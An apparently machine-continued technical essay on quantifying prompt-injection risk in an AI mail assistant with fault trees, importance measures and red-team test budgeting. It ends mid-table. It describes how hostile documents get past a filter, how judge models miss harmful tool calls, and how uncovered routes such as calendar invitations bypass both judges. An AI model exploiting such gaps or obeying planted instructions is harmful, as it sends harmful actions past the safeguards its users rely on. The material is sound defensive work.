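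The judges' failure probability comes from Yang (2026). *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* tested judge models on 560 agent actions that they should have blocked. None of those actions had first got past the mail assistant's filter, so the figure comes from a different setting.

If the two judges fail independently, the calculation is:

- both judges pass the call: 0.105 × 0.105 ≈ 0.0110
- nothing stops the call: 0.0110 + 0.01 − (0.0110 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0209
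- a harmful call runs: 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.0209 ≈ 0.000105

The hazard probability is about 0.000105, or one harmful call for every 9,600 hostile documents. Multiplying a by m doesn't require independence, because m is defined as the rate on documents that the filter missed. Multiplying j1 by j2 assumes that the two judges' misses are independent, but Yang's judges missed the same actions much more often than they would have if that were true. The estimate of 0.000105 is therefore probably too low and is a baseline to correct later.

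The estimated hazard probability also needs an interval. Suppose each of the five values came from 200 independent tests. Because the tree contains only AND and OR gates, raising any value can only raise the result. The team can therefore find limits by calculating the result with the lower ends of all five 95% intervals, then with the upper ends, which gives roughly 0.000014 to 0.0008. This range is too wide because it assumes that all five estimates are wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the hazard probability is about half its value, so after 1,000 tests in total the team would know roughly the order of magnitude.

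### A vote among three models

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, did this kind of calculation for a real system. Their pipeline takes a chemical substance and returns the hazard statements that the European Chemicals Agency lists for it. One AI agent finds the agency's page, a second captures it as images, and a third reads the statements from the images. They wanted to know whether the third step would be more reliable if three models read the images separately and the pipeline used the majority answer.

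The researchers saved the pages for nine substances, among them acetone, nicotine and paracetamol. They gave each page ten times to each of GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model of the kind companies run on their own machines. Server errors spoiled three of the 270 calls, leaving 267. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the agency's list exactly. Two of the substances have a single hazard statement and seven have several. The researchers assumed that 20% of real requests would involve substances with a single statement and 80% would involve substances with several.

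Their failure expression for the vote allows for mistakes by the voter, the code that combines the answers. If v is the probability that the voter fails, then

P(the vote fails) = v + (1 − v) × P(at least two models fail)

The result can't fall below v, however good the models are. The expression slightly overestimates the probability that the models cause a failure, because the voter counts each hazard statement separately. If one model omits the first statement and another omits the second, each statement still gets two votes and the final answer is right.

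The researchers also included a cause of failure that all three models share. It can't be more common than the failures of the best model, so they set its probability to a fraction γ of the best model's failure probability. They treated the rest of each model's failures as independent. With γ = 0 and v = 0.001, they obtained these ranges, each running from the lowest to the highest mean under 32 settings of the prior:

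| Configuration | Failures, one statement | Failures, several statements | Range for the failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.0005 to 0.0361 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 0.0822 to 0.1263 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 0.3390 to 0.3769 |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | | | 0.0357 to 0.0620 |
| Vote, measured on the same runs | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 0.0120 to 0.0499 |

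The vote is much better than the worst model but doesn't clearly match the best one, because two poor models can outvote a good one. At the lower ends of the ranges for substances with several statements, the models' failure probabilities are 0.0003, 0.1021 and 0.4234. The probability that at least two fail is 0.0434, and nearly all of this (0.1021 × 0.4234 = 0.0432) comes from Gemini and Qwen failing together. A designer who compared the vote with the average model would have concluded that the vote was a clear improvement.

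The measured range overlaps the calculated one and lies somewhat lower. If Gemini and Qwen failed independently, both would be expected to fail in about three runs, but there were no such runs. This is weak evidence about how their failures are related, because Gemini failed on only one of the seven substances and Qwen on three. If those substances were random, the two models would have none in common four times in seven.

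The vote failed once, from a cause that the expression leaves out. A server error removed Gemini's answer for acetone, so the voter fell back on requiring the other two models to agree, and one of them had omitted a statement. The mail assistant's gateway could have a similar gap. If it accepted one judge's approval whenever the other timed out, the hazard probability during those timeouts would be about 0.00057, more than five times the baseline.

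Tunctürk and colleagues then varied the two parameters that they had no data for. Part of their sensitivity table reads:

| Shared-cause fraction γ | v = 0 | v = 0.01 | v = 0.05 | v = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0347 to 0.0611 | 0.0443 to 0.0705 | 0.0830 to 0.1080 | 0.1312 to 0.1550 |
| 0.5 | 0.0348 to 0.0654 | 0.0445 to 0.0748 | 0.0831 to 0.1121 | 0.1313 to 0.1589 |
| 1 | 0.0349 to 0.0714 | 0.0446 to 0.0807 | 0.0832 to 0.1178 | 0.1314 to 0.1642 |

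A voter that fails on 5% of requests removes most of the benefit of having three models, because the lower end of the vote's range then reaches that of Gemini alone. The shared cause has little effect, largely because the researchers defined it as a fraction of the best model's failure probability, which is close to zero. The table can't represent a weakness that only the two poorer models share. If Gemini failed only on pages where Qwen failed too, both would fail on about 10% of the substances with several statements, and the vote would be no better than Gemini.

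The calculated range for the vote is 0.0264 wide when the share of single-statement substances is fixed at 20%, and only 0.0382 wide when that share varies from 5% to 35%. More tests of the models would therefore narrow the range more than better data on usage would, at least for the variation the researchers tried.

A team with a usage log could replace that choice with a formula from the same paper. If m of M logged demands belong to a class, the expected share of that class lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s is a small number that sets the degree of caution. If five of 50 logged hostile documents are images and s = 2, the expected share of images is between 9.6% and 13.5%.

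### Nine substances, 267 calls

The weakest part of the study is its sample. Qwen's 30 failures came from three substances, each of which it got wrong on all ten attempts. The 27 repeat failures are evidence that Qwen is consistent, but they reveal very little about how it would handle a substance beyond the nine tested. The Beta update nevertheless counted every call as an independent test.

Tunctürk and colleagues acknowledged this and repeated the analysis with substances as the unit. GPT-5-mini then failed on none of the seven substances with several statements, Gemini on one and Qwen on three. The range widened to 0.0038–0.3351 for GPT-5-mini and to 0.0484–0.4066 for the calculated vote. The order stayed the same, but the ranges are too wide to establish whether the vote is worse than the best model.

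Even the wider ranges reflect only the choice of prior, not sampling uncertainty. For substances with several statements, the original range for Qwen was 0.4234 to 0.4369. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, the 95% credible interval for 30 failures in 70 tests is about 0.32 to 0.55, and even that assumes the 70 calls are independent.

The substances were also a convenience sample, and because their classifications are public, the models may have remembered some answers instead of reading them. The study is most useful as a worked example of the method. For the mail assistant, it suggests testing with many different documents before repeating any.

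### Test inputs that do not match use

The intervals above describe only the inputs that the team tested. Kaur gives an extreme case in which all the harm comes from one kind of input that is common in use but almost absent from the tests, so the system could pass every test and fail on nearly every real demand. To see how much real test sets differ from ordinary use, Kaur compared two public collections of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure, prompts within the collections had an average similarity of 0.18, but their similarity to the real queries was only 0.057.

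That gap is weak evidence about the mail assistant, because its tree covers hostile documents, not ordinary ones. The relevant comparison would be with real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of those. A team can use attacks from its own logs, but these include only the attacks somebody noticed.

Tests designed to break the system are deliberately unrepresentative of real use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, distinguish debug testing, meant to find as many failures as possible, from assessment testing, meant to estimate how often failures occur. A team needs both, but only assessment results can go directly into the Beta update.

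Another mismatch arises when the team counts attempts in one place and prompts in another. Kaur examines a disclosure in which Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and readers can't work out the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience, from the published figures. The gap between the two rates grows quickly with the number of attempts per prompt. In an example from *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), an attack that works 1% of the time appears to work on 98% of prompts if an evaluator tries it 392 times on each and counts any success.

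### Graders that disagree

A team that plants an instruction in a document knows whether the filter caught it, but deciding whether the main model then proposed a harmful call takes judgement, and teams often leave that to a grader. Graders disagree a great deal. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compares seven of them using kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when graders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.232 for the whole panel and ranged from 0.033 to 0.668 for individual pairs.

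Even a fairly good grader can distort the estimate of a small probability. Suppose the model follows 5% of instructions, and the grader recognises 90% of the harmful calls but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. The measured rate will be 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0925, nearly twice the true rate. If the true rate were 1%, the measured rate would be almost six times the true one. If the team knows the grader's error rates, it can recover the true rate by calculating (0.0925 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.05. To measure those error rates, people have to label a sample of the same test results.

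The sample has to come from the same tests because a grader's error rates vary with the attack and the model it grades. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled 6,642 responses that one grader had marked as harmful, and judged only 1,437 of them (22%) to be harmful. Four other graders did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these cases. Accuracy over a whole test run would be higher, because the run would also include many plain refusals that any grader gets right, but a team calculates its failure rate from the flagged cases.

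Graders can also abstain. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a grader abstained on 118 of 2,646 responses, and a second grader judged 88 of those 118 to be successful attacks. Counting abstentions as safe would have missed these attacks.

### Models that change after the test

The team may not know when a component's version changes. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes two ways this happens to models that a company rents from a provider. The provider may keep the model but change something around it, such as a safety filter or a default setting, or it may offer a different model under the same name. In both cases, nothing in the old test result shows that the component has changed.

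*Silent Updates* (2026) gives the example of deepseek-chat, a name that has referred to a succession of DeepSeek models. The model can also change during a test. When Yang requested one model for a set of judge tests, the provider used an older version for 50 of the 112 batches, and for 36 of those the only sign of the substitution was a field in the record of each call.

Asking for a fixed version of a model helps, but its behavior can still change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a model with a fixed version began to refuse two questions it had answered earlier, and that it also changed how often it reasoned before answering. The paper recommends recording the date of every test and repeating a few standard questions to detect such shifts.

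The grader may also change, so that a component's miss rate appears to change when the component has not. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compares versions of models that review scientific papers. With one set of instructions, an older version of Anthropic's Opus accepted 95% of the papers and a newer one 21%. Changing the instructions moved any one version's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between versions ranged from 43 to 79 points.

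The mail assistant's team could run the same 100 hostile documents through the filter every week. If the filter's miss rate doubled, the expected number of misses would rise from 10 to 20, which the team would probably notice. For results that depend on a grader, the team could also save the old transcripts and have the current grader mark them again. Different marks on the same transcripts would show that the grader had changed.

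## Ranking components by their effect on the hazard

The baseline hazard probability for the whole mail assistant is 0.000105. To see how much each of the five basic events affects it, the team can change that event's probability, keep the other four fixed and recalculate. The common importance measures change the probability in different ways, so they can rank the events in different orders.

### Four measures and their formulas

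Let p be the probability of one basic event and h the hazard probability. Let h₁ be the hazard probability if that event is certain (p = 1) and h₀ the hazard probability if it is impossible (p = 0). With independent events,

h = p × h₁ + (1 − p) × h₀

so h is a straight-line function of p. The four measures are:

- **Birnbaum importance**, h₁ − h₀. This is the slope of the line, the change in the hazard probability per unit change in p.
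- **Fussell-Vesely importance**, the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing the event occurs, divided by h. This is the share of the hazard that runs through the event.
- **Risk achievement worth**, h₁/h. This is how many times larger the hazard probability becomes if the event is certain.
- **Risk reduction worth**, h/h₀. This is how many times smaller it becomes if the event is impossible.

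Birnbaum proposed the first importance measure in 1968, according to Ahmad, Murtza and colleagues (2019) in *On the Formalization of Importance Measures using HOL Theorem Proving*. Two other measures, risk reduction worth and risk achievement worth, come from nuclear safety. In *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) recommended the first for choosing improvements and the second for choosing what to maintain most carefully.

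Definitions vary, so readers should check them before comparing published values. *Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures* (Borgonovo, 2006) inverts the ratio for risk reduction worth, writing it as h₀/h, so the most important events have the smallest values. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* also allows differences in place of ratios. Risk achievement worth is then h₁ − h and risk reduction worth is h − h₀, and their sum is the Birnbaum importance.

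Take event u, a harmful call on a route that the judges do not cover. If u is certain, every harmful call that the main model proposes will run, so h₁ = 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005. If u is impossible, a harmful call runs only when both judges pass it, so h₀ = 0.005 × 0.0110 = 0.000055. The Birnbaum importance is 0.005 − 0.000055 ≈ 0.0049, the risk achievement worth is 0.005/0.000105 ≈ 48, and the risk reduction worth is 0.000105/0.000055 ≈ 1.9. The only cut set containing u is {a, m, u}, with probability 0.00005, which gives a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.48. The same steps for the other events give this table, calculated from unrounded values:

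| Basic event | Probability | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | Risk achievement worth | Risk reduction worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: the filter misses the instruction | 0.10 | 0.0010 | 1 | 10 | infinite |
| m: the main model follows it | 0.05 | 0.0021 | 1 | 20 | infinite |
| j1, j2: a judge passes the call (each) | 0.105 | 0.0005 | 0.53 | 5.45 | 2.1 |
| u: the call takes an uncovered route | 0.01 | 0.0049 | 0.48 | 48 | 1.9 |

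### Why u is both first and last

Event u has the highest Birnbaum importance and risk achievement worth, and the lowest Fussell-Vesely importance and risk reduction worth. In their slides on *Risk Assessment*, Haugen and Rausand suggest that an event's importance should depend on its position in the tree, its probability and perhaps the uncertainty about it. Event u is rare, but its position gives it a large effect, because an uncovered route gets a harmful call past both judges at once. Birnbaum importance ignores the event's own probability, so the rarity of u does not lower its score.

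According to Borgonovo, ranking by Birnbaum importance assumes that every probability changes by the same amount, while ranking by Fussell-Vesely importance assumes that every probability changes by the same proportion. Adding 0.01 to u doubles it and raises the mail assistant's hazard probability by 47%, while adding 0.01 to one judge's miss rate raises the hazard probability by only 5%. But cutting that miss rate by a tenth lowers the hazard probability by 5.2%, slightly more than the 4.7% from cutting u by a tenth.

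Risk achievement worth is useful to a red team worried about a hidden weakness. If the developers add a tool but forget to connect it to the judges, and attackers send all their harmful calls through it, the hazard probability rises 48-fold. A phrase that always gets past the filter would raise it tenfold, and a phrase that always gets past one judge would raise it 5.45-fold. These differences partly reflect how often each component already fails. Since h is at least p × h₁, risk achievement worth cannot exceed 1/p, so the complete failure of a filter that already misses a tenth of hostile documents can raise the hazard probability at most tenfold.

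Fussell-Vesely importance shows where the present hazard comes from. The filter and the main model both score 1 because every harmful call requires both to fail, so the measure cannot rank one above the other. It does show that the judges' mistakes and the uncovered routes contribute roughly equally to the hazard.

Risk reduction worth, the natural measure for ranking repairs, assumes that each repair is perfect. The filter and the main model have infinite values because a perfect version of either would eliminate the hazard, but nobody knows how to build one. The uncovered routes have the lowest value in the table, yet the developers might be able to close them all by connecting the calendar and a few other tools to the judges. That would cut the hazard probability by 47%. To get the same cut from the filter, they would have to lower its miss rate from 0.10 to about 0.053.

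In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the chairman of the NRC, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards preferred to avoid this problem by basing decisions on how each option would change the accident frequency. It saw importance measures as useful mainly where that change is hard to calculate. The calculation is easy for a tree with five events, so the team can use the table to find repairs worth considering, then recalculate the hazard probability for each one with a realistic guess at how well it would work.

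The committee was also wary of fixed thresholds. One rule it cited classes a component as high-risk if its Fussell-Vesely importance is above 0.1, if its risk achievement worth is above 100, or if the first is above 0.005 and the second is above 2. Other applications used different numbers, and the committee said nobody knew how any of these choices related to accident frequency. This rule would class all five events in the mail assistant as high-risk, so it would not help in choosing among them.

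### Two judges together

Each judge has a risk achievement worth of 5.45, the lowest in the table. If both judges pass everything, however, nothing stops a harmful call, and the hazard probability rises 48-fold. This is the same increase as when u is certain, so the pair ties for first place on the list of hidden weaknesses. A team that looked only at single events would put the judges at the bottom of that list.

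Adding Fussell-Vesely importances errs in the other direction, by overstating the judges' joint importance. Their two values add up to 1.05, which is impossible for a share, but the pair's true value is still 0.53 because both judges belong to the same cut set. Similarly, the pair's risk reduction worth stays at 2.1, because making one judge perfect already removes that cut set and perfecting the other gains nothing.

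Cheok, Parry and Sherry (1998) concluded in *Use of importance measures in risk-informed regulatory applications* that no simple relationship connects the importance of single components with that of a group. Borgonovo gives rules for special cases. Fussell-Vesely values add up for events under the same OR gate, while a group under one AND gate has the same value as each of its members. In general, the analyst has to change all the group's events together and recalculate. This matters whenever one action affects several components. For example, if both judges run on one rented model and the provider replaces it, both miss rates may change at once.

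In 2001, Borgonovo and Apostolakis introduced a newer measure, the differential importance measure, whose values do add up. An event's importance is its share of the change in h when every probability changes slightly. If all the mail assistant's probabilities change by the same small proportion, the filter and the main model each account for 28% of the change in h, each judge for 15% and the uncovered routes for 13%. Together, the two judges account for 30%, slightly more than the filter. But the measure applies only to small changes and does not capture the 48-fold increase, so a team that fears one prompt could defeat both judges still has to calculate that case separately.

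### Rankings from a wrong tree

Any mistake in the tree carries over to the ranking. If nobody had thought of calendar invitations, the tree would have a single cut set, {a, m, j1, j2}. Each judge's Fussell-Vesely importance would rise from 0.53 to 1, the same as the filter's and the main model's. The uncovered routes, which account for nearly half the hazard, would not appear in the ranking.

A wrong gate can distort the ranking just as much. Suppose the gateway runs a call if either judge approves it, so that the AND gate between the judges should be an OR gate. The Birnbaum importance of u then falls to 0.0040 and that of each judge rises to 0.0044, while the filter and the main model reach 0.010 and 0.021. Event u drops from first place to last because of one gateway setting, which the team could have checked without running any tests.

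The values for the judges also assume that the judges fail independently. Fussell (1975), in *How to Hand-Calculate System Reliability and Safety Characteristics*, listed independent component failures among the assumptions of his method for calculating importance. Borgonovo points out that when failures are dependent, an analyst who sets one event's probability to 1 must also change the other probabilities to their values given that event. If the judges tend to miss the same calls, the risk achievement worth of 5.45 is too low by an amount that depends on how many misses they share.

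Even in a correct tree, errors in the probabilities can change the order. The handbook reports that in many past analyses, fewer than 20% of the basic events contributed more than 90% of the top event's probability, and importance values fell into groups that differed by orders of magnitude. Imprecise data could hardly change such a ranking. The mail assistant's ranking is more sensitive to these errors, because the judges' Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.53 is very close to the 0.48 for the uncovered routes.

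In *Fault Trees for Decision Making in Systems Analysis*, Lambert (1975) described an early computer program for ranking basic events. He suggested that future versions give each failure rate a probability distribution and simulate how much the rankings vary. *Epistemic Uncertainty in the Ranking and Categorization of Probabilistic Safety Assessment Model* (2008) develops this idea into a table of the probabilities that one event is more important than another. The analyst draws a value for every input from its distribution, calculates the importance measures, repeats this many times and counts how often each event ranks above each of the others.

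Suppose the team observed 21 misses in 200 tests of each judge, and two uncovered routes among 200 harmful calls. With Beta(1, 1) priors, u has a higher Fussell-Vesely importance than the judges in nearly 60% of the draws, although it ranks below them in the table. This is partly because the prior has a large effect when the count is as small as two, raising the mean estimate of u from 0.010 to 0.015. The team should treat u and the judges as tied on this measure. u's lead in Birnbaum importance is much safer. With the other values unchanged, u would stay ahead until each judge missed about 20% of harmful calls, when the main model would overtake it.

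### Which component to test

Where to test depends on what a test would accomplish as well as on how much each event affects the hazard. The handbook recommends using importance measures to allocate resources, including testing, and reports that various industries have saved as much as 40% of their resources by doing so. But tests in a power plant often lead to repairs. When engineers test a standby pump and find it broken, they fix it, and the pump becomes more likely to work when the plant needs it. A red-team test that sends 200 hostile documents to a filter does not itself change the filter. Unless the developers use the failures to improve it, the test only gives the team a better estimate of the filter's miss rate, which is of little use if the team already knows the rate well.

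The team can allow for this by multiplying each event's Birnbaum importance by the standard error of its probability. The standard error is the typical size of the error in p, and Birnbaum importance converts an error in p into an error in h. The product is therefore the typical error in the hazard probability that comes from that event. With n independent tests, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 200 tests of each component, the results are:

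| Basic event | Birnbaum | Standard error | Product | Share of the variance of h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.0010 | 0.021 | 0.000022 | 16% |
| m | 0.0021 | 0.015 | 0.000032 | 35% |
| j1, j2 (each) | 0.0005 | 0.022 | 0.000011 | 4% |
| u | 0.0049 | 0.007 | 0.000035 | 40% |

The last column squares the products because independent errors combine by adding their variances. These shares are approximate because they leave out the small effect of several estimates being wrong at once.

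*A measure of uncertainty importance for components in fault trees* (Bier, 1983) is an early work on this kind of measure. *A Robust Measure of Uncertainty Importance for Use in Fault Tree System Analysis* (Iman and Hora, 1990) compares three versions. The first is the expected reduction in the variance of the top event's frequency if the analyst learned an event's true probability. For the mail assistant, this equals the square of the product in the table, because h is linear in each probability. The other two use the logarithm of the frequency and shifts in the quantiles of its distribution. Iman and Hora found advantages and disadvantages in all three.

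In the table, u is still first and the judges are still last, but the order changes when the components have had different numbers of tests. Suppose the team already has results for u from 20,000 harmful calls. Its Birnbaum importance is still 0.0049, the highest of the five, but its standard error falls to 0.0007 and its share of the variance to less than 1%. Further tests of u would be almost useless, and the main model, now with 58% of the variance, would be the better target. A component with low importance can also move up the ranking. If a judge had been tested only 20 times, its product would be 0.000036, about the same as for u after 200 tests.

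The products show where the largest errors are, but the team needs an allocation formula to turn them into numbers of tests.

The calculation also changes if one estimate is used for several events. The 0.105 figure for both judges comes from the same published study, so if it is too low for one judge, it is probably too low for the other. In such cases the handbook advises analysts to draw a single value in a simulation and use it for all the events. The judges' two products then add directly, to 0.000023, which ranks the pair level with the filter.

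The standard error covers only the random variation from running a finite number of tests. Yang's 560 test cases would give the judges' miss rate a standard error of 0.013, but they came from a different setting. The handbook calls doubt about whether data apply to the current case "tolerance" uncertainty and warns that it is often much larger than statistical uncertainty. If the team judged that its own judges' miss rate could easily differ from Yang's figure by 0.05, the product for the pair would be 0.000052. The judges would then be the largest source of uncertainty in the hazard probability and the first component to test.

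## Dividing the test budget

A team can use red-team tests to estimate the hazard probability more precisely or to find faults for the developers to repair. These goals need different allocation formulas, which can divide the same 2,000 tests differently among the components. In the mail assistant, the uncovered routes get the most tests if the team wants to measure the hazard but can get the fewest if the team wants to reduce it.

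### Splitting tests to measure the hazard

After n tests, a basic event with Birnbaum importance B and probability p contributes about B²p(1 − p)/n to the variance of the hazard probability. This is the square of the product used earlier to rank the events by uncertainty.

Suppose one test of a component costs c. An extra test lowers the variance by about B²p(1 − p)/n², so an extra unit of money lowers it by B²p(1 − p)/(cn²). If this figure were higher for the filter than for a judge, the team could reduce the variance by moving money from the judge to the filter. In the best split, the figure is therefore the same for every component. This makes n² proportional to B²p(1 − p)/c, so

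n is proportional to B × √(p(1 − p)/c)

A component gets more tests if its failures matter more, its results vary more or its tests are cheaper. The number of tests falls more slowly than their price rises. If a component's tests cost four times as much as those of an otherwise similar component, it gets half as many tests and takes twice the money.

For 2,000 tests of equal cost, the mail assistant's baseline values give this split:

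| Basic event | B | √(p(1 − p)) | Product | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: the filter misses the instruction | 0.0010 | 0.300 | 0.00031 | 397 |
| m: the main model follows it | 0.0021 | 0.218 | 0.00046 | 577 |
| j1, j2: a judge passes the call (each) | 0.0005 | 0.307 | 0.00016 | 202 |
| u: the call takes an uncovered route | 0.0049 | 0.099 | 0.00049 | 623 |

The proportions do not depend on the size of the budget. If the team keeps 300 tests for open-ended search, it can divide the other 1,700 in the same way, with about 340 for the filter, 490 for the main model, 170 for each judge and 530 for the uncovered routes.

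### How much the formula gains

With this split, the standard error of the hazard probability is about 0.0000353. With 400 tests for each component it would be about 0.0000387, so the formula reduces the error by only 9%. A team that used equal shares would need about 2,400 tests in total to do as well. Either way, the standard error is more than a third of the hazard probability.

The gain is small because the largest product in the table is only about three times the smallest. If one product were far larger than the other four, equal shares would put four-fifths of the tests where they do little to reduce the standard error, which would be about 2.2 times the minimum achievable.

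Unequal test costs can also make the formula more valuable. Suppose the two judges are slow, expensive models, and a test of either costs nine times as much as a test of any other component. With equal numbers of tests, a budget of 2,000 units would cover about 95 per component. Under the formula, the same budget would cover about 48 tests of each judge, 283 of the filter, 411 of the main model and 444 of the uncovered routes, and the standard error would be 37% lower.

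Earlier results have a similar effect. If the team already has results from 20,000 tests of the uncovered routes, dividing the 2,000 new tests among the other four components by the formula gives a standard error 18% lower than dividing them equally would.

The team needs p to plan the tests that will estimate p, but a rough guess is usually good enough. If the team plans with u = 0.01 when the true value is 0.03, the standard error will be only about 2% higher than with the best split. A guess of zero is more dangerous, because the formula then assigns no tests to that component. If a component has no misses in 20 trial tests, the team could replace the observed rate with the posterior mean under a Beta(1, 1) prior, which is 1/22, or about 0.045.

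*An allocation scheme for estimating the reliability of a parallel-series system* (2012) deals with unknown probabilities by testing in two stages. The engineer uses the first-stage results to decide how to divide the rest of the sample. The paper shows that, as the sample grows, the variance of the reliability estimate approaches the lowest that any division could achieve.

Dividing the test budget this way doesn't reduce errors that the variance formula leaves out. If the two judges always missed the same calls, the mail assistant's hazard probability would be about 0.00057, more than five times the baseline. Using the formula lowers the standard error by only 0.0000034, which is trivial in comparison.

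### When every test succeeds

When some components fail so rarely that the team expects no failures during testing, the formula is of little use. The team then aims to prove the lowest possible upper bound on the hazard probability. *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2022) gives a method for this that uses the minimal cut sets directly.

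One method is to add up the tests of all the components in each cut set and take the smallest total, N_min. If no test has failed, the 95% upper bound on the system's failure probability is about 3/N_min, the same as if the complete system had passed N_min tests.

To see why the tests add up, suppose both members of a two-member cut set fail together on a fraction q of demands. Each component then fails on at least that fraction. With n₁ tests of one and n₂ of the other, the chance that no test finds a failure is at most (1 − q)^(n₁ + n₂). This bound requires independent tests but not independent component failures, so it still holds for two learned models with the same weaknesses.

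The best plan maximizes the number of tests that the least-tested cut set receives. In the paper's example, five components have the cut sets {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {1, 3, 4} and {5}. The best plan gives 20% of the tests to each of components 1, 2 and 3, none to component 4, and 40% to component 5, which is a cut set on its own. With 20,000 tests, every cut set gets 8,000, and the bound is about 0.000375. An earlier strategy divides the tests equally among components 1, 2 and 5, which gives the least-tested cut sets only 6,667.

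In the mail assistant, both cut sets contain the filter and the main model, so any division of 2,000 tests between those two would give N_min = 2,000 and a bound of 0.0015, even with no tests of the judges. But the bound requires that the tests find no failures, and the filter misses about one hostile document in ten. The method would therefore suit a system whose parts almost never fail, but red teams usually have to deal with components that fail more often.

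### Combining failure data in a fault tree

Teams usually start with some data, some of which may concern a group of components or the whole system. Standard programs for nuclear fault trees used data only for the basic events, even though plants also recorded failures of complete subsystems. In *A Fully Bayesian Approach for Combining Multilevel Failure Information*, Hamada, Martz and colleagues (2003) developed a way to combine all these records and then choose which further tests to run.

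The analyst starts with a Beta distribution for the probability of each basic event and updates it with test results. The minimal cut sets give a formula for the probability h of the top event in terms of the basic-event probabilities. If the top event has occurred x times in n separate trials, the likelihood of that record is proportional to hˣ(1 − h)ⁿ⁻ˣ. The analyst multiplies the joint distribution of the basic-event probabilities by this factor. Sets of probabilities that fit the system's record poorly become less likely, so data about the whole system also improves the estimates for its parts.

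The result is no longer a simple Beta distribution, so a computer draws thousands of samples from it. The trials at different levels must also be separate, because using both a component failure and a system failure from one trial would count the same evidence twice. The paper suggests using such a trial to check the tree instead, since a system failure that the tree does not predict means the tree is inadequate.

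A later missile example shows how information about a whole system can change the estimates for its parts. Graves and Hamada (2008), in *Assessing System Reliability and Allocating Resources*, analysed a heat-seeking missile with five subsystems, all of which had to work for the missile to work. Experts put the missile's reliability at about 0.43, lower than the data on its parts implied. The analysis attributed most of the discrepancy to the first subsystem, which had the least data. The median estimate of that subsystem's reliability was 0.655, compared with 0.851 under an older method that did not use system-level information in this way.

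This could mislead a team with learned components. Suppose the mail assistant runs more harmful calls than its tree predicts because both judges miss the same calls. If the tree treats the judges as independent, the calculation can account for the extra harmful calls only by raising the failure probabilities of individual components, and it will tend to raise them most for the least-tested components. The team might then spend its next tests on a component that works as well as the team had thought.

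### Choosing the next tests with a genetic algorithm

To choose follow-on tests, Hamada and colleagues used a tree with five basic events, one intermediate event and a top event. They assumed a test costs $1 for a basic event, $3 for the intermediate event and $10 for the top event. For each possible plan, they simulated the results many times and calculated how much the 90% interval for the top event would shrink. They scored the plan by the 75th percentile of the ratio between the new and old interval lengths, so a good plan had to work well in most simulations, not just on average.

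There are too many possible plans to try them all. The researchers therefore used a genetic algorithm, which starts with random plans, combines and alters the better ones, and repeats this over many generations. After 100 generations, it produced these plans:

| Budget | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Event 4 | Event 5 | Higher-level events | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 54 | 11 | 5 | 22 | 6 | 0 | 0.50 |
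| $250 | 151 | 31 | 21 | 37 | 10 | 0 | 0.31 |

Event 1 gets more than half the tests although it is the least likely to occur, with a starting probability of about 0.01. It belongs to both cut sets that have only two members, so its Birnbaum importance is by far the highest. The square-root formula gives almost the same allocation without any simulation. It divides 98 tests into about 55, 14, 5, 20 and 4 when applied to the means of the starting distributions.

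The simpler formula is therefore probably good enough for a small tree with little earlier data. The simulation is more useful when the team has records at several levels, or can choose between testing a component and testing a larger part of the system. In the example, a test of the top event costs as much as ten tests of a basic event, and the algorithm never chose it, though it might at different prices.

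A genetic algorithm may also miss the best plan. Graves and Hamada used one to allocate a $1,000 test budget for a system of two subsystems. The resulting plan included 175 tests of the second subsystem and 473 tests of that subsystem's three components. When they moved all the subsystem money to the components by hand, the uncertainty score improved slightly, from 0.0734 to 0.0714. Neither plan tested the first subsystem, whose two components back each other up.

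### Splitting tests to find faults

When the aim is repair, a test is valuable if it reveals a fault that the developers can fix. Software engineers call the problem of dividing such tests among components the testing resource allocation problem. Most solutions use a reliability growth model, which predicts how many faults testing will find as the effort increases. The most common is the Goel-Okumoto model:

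faults found = a(1 − exp(−bT))

Here a is the number of faults at the start, b is the rate at which testing finds each remaining fault, and T is the testing effort. These symbols are unrelated to the basic events in the mail assistant's tree. The model assumes that testing finds faults at a rate of b times the number left, so the rate is ab at first and ab × exp(−bT) after T units of effort.

To find the most faults with a fixed total effort, a team should make the final rate of discovery equal in every component it tests. Otherwise it could find more by moving a day of testing from a component with a lower rate to one with a higher rate. If λ is the common rate, which mathematicians call the Lagrange multiplier, then

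T = ln(ab/λ)/b

The team adjusts λ until the efforts add up to the budget. A component whose initial rate ab is below λ would get a negative effort, so the team gives it nothing and recalculates for the others.

Pietrantuono (2020), in *On the testing resource allocation problem*, illustrates this with five components of a homeland security system. The budget is 100 units of effort, such as days, and the values of a and b are hypothetical:

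| Component | a | b | Best split: days | Faults found | Split by code size: days | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 120 | 0.0941 | 18.95 | 99.83 | 18.39 | 98.74 |
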